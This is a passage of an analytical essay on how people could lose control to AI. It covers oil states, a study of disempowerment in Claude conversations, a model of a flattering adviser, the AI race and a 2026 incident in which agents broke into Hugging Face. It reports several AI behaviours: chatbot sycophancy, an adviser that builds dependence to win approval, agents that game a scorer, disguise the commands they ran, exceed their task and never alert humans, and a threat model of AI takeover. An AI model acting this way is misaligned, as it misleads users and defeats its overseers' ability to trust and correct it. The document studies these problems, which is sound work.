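Even the most oil-dependent dictatorship needs soldiers, officials and people to run the oil fields. Ross found that oil exporters had larger military budgets, but no sign that they had more soldiers as a share of the workforce. Iran spent much of its oil money on its armed forces before 1979. Its oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and the following February the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy's government fell. AI that could run oil fields and patrol streets would have removed both threats to the Shah. The comparison with oil may therefore understate the danger of AI for people who live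 under a dictatorship.

The comparison with oil states may be too pessimistic for people in established democracies. The statistics mostly show oil helping dictators stay in power, not turning democracies into dictatorships, and many leading AI companies are in the United States. However, oil has never made most of a democracy's voters unnecessary to its economy, so no past case shows how long their votes would protect them if AI did.

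### What people ask a chatbot to decide

*Who's in Charge?* looks at individuals instead of governments. Two of its four authors also wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic, the company whose chatbot they studied. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about forests than they really do, or write their letter to the planners and get their opinion wrong.

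The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. In a severe case, a chatbot might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance. In tests, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, so many moderate cases could still have been rated severe.

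Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. But the researchers point out that at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind daily.

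About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health or society and less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, users asked for one romantic message after another and sent them almost word for word. A few came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

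The conversations support the idea that people often hand over their judgement without being pressed to. In moderate and severe cases where users relied on Claude's moral opinions, nearly all had asked for a verdict, and few disagreed with it. But the cases in which users' view of reality was distorted are harder to explain structurally. In most of them, the chatbot flattered the user by agreeing with a belief it should have questioned, and the user then built on its answer. Developers generally don't want a chatbot to flatter users this way, so a habit of doing so is a mild form of misaligned goal.

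The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though they stayed below 10 per cent. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took months, which a release alone can't easily explain. People were discussing personal subjects more often, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The people who choose to rate conversations may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have less reason to rate technical answers, so personal conversations become a larger share of the rated conversations.

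Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. They also approved of conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false, but gave low ratings when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. A company that trained its chatbot to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

To see whether this was already happening, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a model trained to predict human preferences choose among them. Its choices did not much change how common disempowering answers were. A version that avoided them whenever it could did make them less common. This small replacement test shows that how developers train a chatbot affects the outcome, but not whether a company could afford to choose the more cautious version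 if its competitors didn't.

The study covers one product, and Claude's users may not resemble other people. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't tell what people did next or whether they came to rely on Claude more over time. The study also had no comparison group, so Andersen and Ross's objection to studying only countries with oil applies here too. People have always asked friends, priests and fortune-tellers whether to leave a partner, and nobody knows how many of these users would have handed the decision to someone else without Claude.

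The definition also leaves out the kind of delegation that matters most to the gradual disempowerment argument. Losing a skill doesn't count unless a person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars doesn't count as disempowered. Conversations about software made up about 40 per cent of the total and look almost harmless by this standard. If a company handed all its programming to AI and lost the people who understood the code, as the freight company lost its planners, that loss would barely appear in the results.

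### An adviser that can only talk

AI safety researchers use the term "boxing" for restricting an AI system, for example by only letting it answer questions. This looks like a simple safeguard because people can always ignore the answers. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, models what happens if people gradually stop ignoring them.

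Oberman defines reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after every message:

new reliance = (1 − fading) × old reliance + growth × (1 − old reliance)

Reliance fades when nothing maintains it. How much it grows depends on the adviser's message, and growth slows as reliance approaches 1 because the user has less independence left to lose. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which adds no reliance, or a more flattering and slightly less useful answer, which increases it. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. The model assumes that people who already rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer more highly.

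Suppose that a flattering answer costs the adviser 0.1 in approval and has a growth rate of 0.1, that reliance never fades, and that each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval in every later round. The adviser also values each round only 0.55 times as much as the one before. If it flatters a new user once, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10. The extra approval this brings in later rounds is worth

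0.10 × (0.55 + 0.55² + 0.55³ + …) ≈ 0.122

This is more than the 0.1 the adviser lost by flattering, so it gains overall. A second flattering answer adds 0.09 to reliance, bringing it to 0.19. That increase is worth 0.110, which is still more than 0.1. A third would add 0.081, worth only 0.099, so the adviser stops flattering and gives helpful answers from then on. If it valued each round 0.45 times as much as the one before, it would never start flattering. At 0.9, it would flatter the user for 21 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 89 per cent of the time.

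The main theorem is about a safety check that testers run once, before release. Suppose they confirm that new users ignore the adviser, and that no message can shift a user's behaviour by more than the user's current reliance. Every message will always meet the second condition, because a message only affects the part of a user's behaviour that already follows advice, but reliance itself can keep rising. Oberman proves that low initial reliance puts no useful limit on how much control a user could eventually lose, unless the testers also account for how far ahead the adviser plans. If the adviser is patient enough, the loss can come arbitrarily close to total.

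Control here means what people can secure for themselves, whatever the adviser says. A person who relies completely on a kind adviser has therefore lost control, even if all the advice is good, because they could not resist if the adviser changed.

A limit on how much a user relies on the adviser would protect part of the user's control if the conversation can't change that limit. Wiping the adviser's memory can also help, because it leaves less time for flattery to benefit the adviser. In one of Oberman's examples, flattery first becomes worthwhile when the memory lasts 16 rounds. Neither safeguard can undo decisions people have already made on bad advice or restore skills they have lost.

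The theorem assumes a simplified person who either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Real people can also learn from advice, notice flattery or find another adviser. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit the assumption that reliance brings approval, but they don't measure how much.

The flattering adviser fits the agent-centred account better, since its reward gives it a reason, perhaps unintended by its developer, to make people dependent. But reliance can also grow without such a strategy. Oberman gives the example of someone who uses an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. If reliance grows at a rate of 0.1 with every useful answer and fades at a rate of 0.05 a round, it settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds, whatever the adviser's goals. The structural account needs this kind of case, but Oberman doesn't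 estimate either rate from real users.

### Getting influence back

Oil made democracy less likely on average across many rulers with different beliefs, which favours a structural explanation under the replacement test. The pressure that mattered was a government's need for its own people, and competition between states had little to do with it. Oil money suddenly reduced that need in the 1970s, so the decade came close to a pressure test.

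Oil has not made dictatorship permanent. Nigeria and Indonesia both moved towards democracy around the end of the 1990s. Ross also cites a study of Jordan, which has little oil but received a lot of foreign aid and money from citizens working abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, the government faced more pressure to give people a say. People can regain influence when a government runs short of outside income and needs them again. Oil income can shrink because prices fall or fields run dry, but AI that kept getting cheaper might never leave a government short of income.

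People can stop using a chatbot much more easily than citizens can replace a government, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. Among the Claude users who had apparently acted on false beliefs, some had ended relationships or lost money, and most still believed what Claude had told them.

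## The race between AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems say that they would like to go more slowly, but that no company can do so alone without falling too far behind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. European leaders also said they had no choice in 1914, and their saying so was little evidence that it was true. But in November 2026 one AI company did slow down a little, so the claim can now be checked against what happened.

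### Why careful teams take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race could push even cautious developers into danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

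A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose company A has a capability of 1.5, company B has 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9, it scores 0.6. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it nearly an even chance of success. B prefers this to a win for A, which would be worth nothing to it. A and B therefore keep cutting their precautions until A's safety level reaches 0.4. A then scores 1.1, which B could match only by taking no precautions, so A wins the race with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

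If enmity is only 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.8. B would have to cut its own level to 0.4 to catch up, so it could expect 0.4 from winning. It can expect just as much from letting A win, because 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.4. The risk of disaster is now 20 per cent, although neither company has become any better at building AI. In general, when everyone's capability is known:

leader's safety level = lead over the second team / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

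A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

A less obvious result of the model is that ignorance can be safer. Suppose each company's capability could be anything from 0 to 2 and neither company knows even its own. If one cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a percentage point to the risk of disaster. At enmity 1 the gain and the loss cancel out, so both companies can stay at full safety. With five companies, each would win only a fifth of the time, so the added risk applies less often while the gain stays the same, and they all cut their safety levels to 0.4.

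The formulas give these risks of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each company knows | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A company that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. But if companies know only their own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra competitors make the race safer because a weak company is less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, which are the better remedy.

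The model leaves out governments, customers and warning signs, and assumes one prize for whoever finishes first. Scott Alexander questions that assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but all developed countries now have it and the balance of power stayed much the same. AI could differ if it speeds up AI research, because a small lead might then grow.

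The model supports the structural account less clearly than it may seem to. Competition explains why the winner skimped on precautions, but the disaster comes from an AI that the winner failed to make safe. The race would do no harm if safety required no sacrifice.

### Promises to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

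Some companies promised to stop AI development under certain conditions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set themselves.

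Some companies then weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision. Company A behaves similarly, lowering its safety level because a rival has lowered its own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. It would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

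Anthropic's reason was that stopping while less careful competitors carried on would not make anyone safer. That may be true, but it made the promise least reliable in the situation it was written for. Money added to the pressure from rivals. According to Quartz, Amodei had written in January 2026 that the trillions of dollars at stake in AI were a "trap".

### Handing AI research over to AI

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised the work. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI is moving in the same direction. It reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, and it hopes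 to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Piper (2026) takes these figures from the companies' own announcements and argues that people misunderstand them. Most people think the companies are making a consumer product, but they are increasingly trying to automate their own jobs. Piper expects hundreds of thousands of AI agents to do the research, while people read reports written by other AIs and try to check that the work is still on track. Each new model would speed up work on the next, so the reports would arrive faster than anyone could read them.

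The argument rests mainly on a shortage of human attention. If 2,000 researchers supervise 200,000 agents, each researcher has 100 agents to watch and less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The agents may also work much faster than people do.

Neither company says it wants to lose control. A company could check a sample of its agents' work, as an auditor checks a sample of receipts, but it would have to understand that work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. A company can use other AI systems to explain the results, but it then has to decide whether to trust those systems.

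If Piper is right, this would be passive loss of control. But it doesn't fully fit the structural account, because the handover is a deliberate policy that specific people could change. The companies also have motives other than competition. OpenAI says that automated research will produce models that directly improve human welfare, and it might want such models even if it had no rivals. Piper believes that the public would try to stop the companies if it knew what they were planning, in which case the outcome would depend on politics.

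### One company waits six weeks

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face in July had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

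The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed the idea by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, had dissented two days earlier.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it had decided that it first needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely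 more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a first step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

This is the closest thing so far to an experiment on whether a company can slow down in the middle of the race, and it shows at least that one can. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and nobody had forced it to wait. A chief executive might have feared that the share price would collapse, but it rose by about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence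 that investors reward caution.

However, the six-week delay may have achieved very little. Anthropic put off one training run, but its research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the group's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

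This figure comes from a forecasting model, not a measurement. It also doesn't measure what Amodei wanted, which was time to improve security and alignment before training began. Six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Outsiders can't yet judge whether Anthropic used the time well. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick.

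The 14-day wait looks more useful. Lifland estimates that if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. But Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

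Amodei asks for a wait of 60 to 90 days if every company has to observe it, but only 14 days when his own company waits alone. The longer wait is roughly four to six times the shorter one, which gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Competition may not explain the whole gap, because Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment, and people often start experiments small. Still, we would expect this kind of gap if the structural explanation is right.

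### Why not stop?

Critics find this far too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his view, the driver should stop, but Anthropic is offering only to slow to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude each came with a 14-day wait, the total would be only 12 weeks.

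*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the first part of this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If things go well 80 per cent of the time when Anthropic leads a fast race, but only 60 per cent of the time when somebody else does, then the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points if Anthropic drops out and the others carry on.

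The arithmetic is right, but any company can use it. If OpenAI's leaders believe that they are the careful ones, they can conclude from the same calculation that they should continue, and so can the leaders of every other competitor. The companies can't all be the safest, but each can act reasonably on its own estimate, and none will stop. This can happen without any AI system having misaligned goals, although the calculation is worrying mostly because AI might be misaligned.

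Amodei also believes a leading company can make competition favour safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety benefit does not justify the acceleration, because competitors copy Anthropic's speed along with its precautions, and the precautions are still inadequate.

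If one company's restraint achieves so little, the obvious next step is for companies to agree to slow down together. Critch's imaginary company boards found that competition law was an obstacle, and Amodei likewise says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse, and proposes ways to organise safety talks in the meantime. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully agree to slow down might also use the agreement to keep new competitors out. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his own company was winning it. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but denies that anything about it is inevitable, because regulation determines which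 behaviour is profitable.

### Races that rewarded safety

The best evidence for Karpf's view comes from other industries. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor collect it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. American steamboat owners, mine owners, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers once competed by neglecting safety. They could do so because other people suffered the consequences, as in the example of the 1,000 companies that pollute one another's water. The race ended once regulators made companies bear the consequences themselves.

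Safety can even help a company to win. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason in each case, though these are too few companies to prove it. They describe the opposite in social media, where TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond. It is much harder to show that an algorithm harmed a teenager than to see which company made a car that hit someone.

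"AI as Normal Technology" sees no general reason for countries to race each other to the bottom on AI safety, because a country that neglects safety mostly hurts its own people. Countries competed to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of accidents held nuclear power back in many places.

These examples refute the claim that competition always defeats caution, but they apply less well to the leading AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about how people use AI, and say they are less concerned about races to develop it. They leave out military AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company other than their developer, so not all accidents stay local. Narayanan and Kapoor had also seen no rapid adoption of AI for important tasks when they wrote. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption will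 be slow, and the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in half a year.

Deliberate efforts to hold a technology back have had mixed results. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed the work after settling on safety rules at a conference the following year. They were a small community with little money at stake. The 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons had much wider support, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept making them.

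Narayanan and Kapoor give two more cases, nuclear weapons and encryption, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of inspections, diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was possible partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. The US government tried to restrict encryption software but failed, and eventually withdrew the controls. They think AI is more like encryption, because the basic methods are public and a rival state can catch up within months. Limits on chip exports would delay a rival by a few months at most. Together, their two essays suggest that a government can make every company that sells AI in its country test it first, but will struggle to stop companies elsewhere from developing the same capabilities.

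Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States can't slow down for that long unless China does too. He would pause AI research now and try hard to negotiate, then resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. Some officials reject the idea before anyone has tried it. An article in Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, then US defence secretary, as saying that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A belief like that can create a race even if the other side would have preferred a deal, much as the belief in a quick attack did before 1914.

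Governments have agreed on little so far. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the model's terms, the companies that signed may have lowered the enmity between them, but each still faces a strong competitor that has promised nothing. The United States and China have made some progress, and Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

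### If other people ran the companies

The industry's history comes close to a replacement test. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 that Google would control advanced AI. Some of OpenAI's senior staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted more caution, and Musk started xAI in the same year he signed the pause letter. Each time, people who distrusted the leaders of the race ran another company in it. This favours a structural explanation, but people who thought the race too dangerous to join never became chief executives, so we can't see what they would have done. The choice of leader still affects the details. Anthropic waited six weeks, and a different company in its place might not have.

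If every model reliably did what its developer wanted, the companies would still compete, and people might still lose track of the research. But the most likely route from the race to a catastrophe would be gone. A developer that had not understood its system's last hundred experiments could still ask the system to stop and explain what it had done.

Under the pressure test, a company without rivals would take full precautions in the example with capabilities from 0 to 2. A real company without rivals would probably still want to build powerful AI, only more slowly. In his first essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is a reason to hurry unrelated to competitors. The timing of the delay may also be a clue. The commenter who did the arithmetic suspects that Anthropic now worries less about Chinese companies because it has become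 harder for them to copy American models. If this guess is right, Anthropic slowed down when the pressure eased, as the structural account would predict.

The reversal test is easiest to pass now, because a company that took its research back from AI would lose speed, and the loss grows with every task that AI takes over. In February 2026 it would have been very small. It will grow further if researchers get out of practice at work they no longer do, as the freight company found when its planners had gone. Governments can also step in. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. But a developer can keep using a model for its own research after it stops selling it, and Piper expects human oversight to shrink in that research.

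## The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In most of the cases so far, people could lose control even though each machine did roughly what its owner asked. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on practice problems. OpenAI had not asked for this, Hugging Face was not part of the test, and many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the break-in was beyond their task. Defenders of the agent-centred account had long predicted behaviour of this general kind, though for reasons that only partly match what happened.

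### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the prediction as a chain of premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers whether all of these will come true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems make plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.
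2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
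6. This destroys humanity's long-term potential, which makes it an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, and multiplied the results:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In 2022 he raised the total from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. He calls the estimate highly unstable. Changing the third premise's probability from 40 per cent to 80 per cent, for example, would double the total.

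The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to win at chess could both use more computers, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. A system can therefore come into conflict with people without disliking them or valuing power for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasts this kind of conflict with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stop anyone from cleaning it up.

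Competition also supports the second premise of this argument, because a company that fears its rivals has a stronger incentive to build such systems. The third premise allows that safe systems may be possible, so the argument still depends on people choosing to use an unsafe one. Carlsmith lists competition among the main factors that could lead them to do so, along with the fact that other people would bear much of the harm.

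### Grace's objections

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts is also worried about AI, but thinks the usual argument has gaps. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) first examines the term "goal-directed". A system that always takes whichever action best serves a single goal would have reason to control almost everything, but a useful system might work differently. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that follows a vast number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would tidy reliably without looking for a cleverer way to do so. Companies might even prefer such machines, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

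Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI system's values would be disastrous, because people's values differ too, and a future shaped by a slightly misaligned system might be no worse than one shaped by a stranger. Other writers had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single element, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the result. Grace replies that leaving the nose out of a face would also ruin it, yet image generators trained on photographs rarely make that mistake.

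Grace's most interesting objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. A corporation pursues profit, which is not what people ultimately care about. It can do things no individual can, and it gathers money and influence because they help it make more profit. Corporations do a lot of damage, but few people expect them to end human civilisation. Grace argues that if something holds corporations back, anyone making the case against AI has to explain why the same thing won't hold AI back.

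Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that corporations are still limited by what people can do, and that human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a corporation without people. An executive who wants to poison a river needs engineers to build the pipe, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. This is a strong reply, but it also supports the structural account, because companies that replaced all their staff, as in Critch's production web, would lose that restraint even if nobody had built an AI system that sought power.

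### What the agents did

In late July, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at the company.

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received software with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because some of the flaws can't be used to get the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

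Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that other agents also used. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages there. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned tasks, and others could veto a plan. On 11 July, agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown security flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 eventually took part in the attack, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

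### What they were trying to achieve

The agents did not need to steal the answers, because within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it already had.

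Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent, but the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises agents looking up solutions more. Both accounts describe a form of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score.

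The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain. To get results that would help the others, several ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempts at the task. Many of these agents had little to lose, since they believed they had already been disqualified for seeing the flag in the wrong way. But agents also shared tools that didn't help with their own task, and one was persuaded to give up its run while it still had a very large budget.

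The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and their reasoning often shows that they understood this. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused. One agent that had helped start the attack vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

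Agents also tampered with the records of their work. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small tests, apparently in preparation for tricking the scorer. The agents rarely mentioned hiding anything from people, but people would have had to rely on the same records.

### What the investigators could not establish

The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not run new experiments on the main research model because OpenAI had locked it away. They also do not know why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, suddenly stopped on 12 July. The attack might have gone much further if those agents had continued.

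Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing the agents too kindly. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI was allowed to remove unpublished information from the report. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

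### Dangerous agents or a careless company?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives the more alarming interpretation in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She compares the attack with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. She thinks the July attack was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. After another jump of this size, agents could be motivated to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed more of its work to AI.

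A reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This fits the agents' interest in the scorer, but it fits less well with the agents that helped others to their own disadvantage, unless they had come to treat the group's work as their task. OpenAI thinks something like this happened. It trains some agents to cooperate and believes the habit spread to situations where they were supposed to work alone.

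The attack weakens Grace's argument somewhat. The agents invented new routes to a high score and divided the work among hundreds of copies, which is not much like a robot following simple rules. They had also learned what people wanted well enough to say that the attack was out of bounds, but most went ahead. Likewise, a model can learn what a face looks like and still draw something else if its training rewards that.

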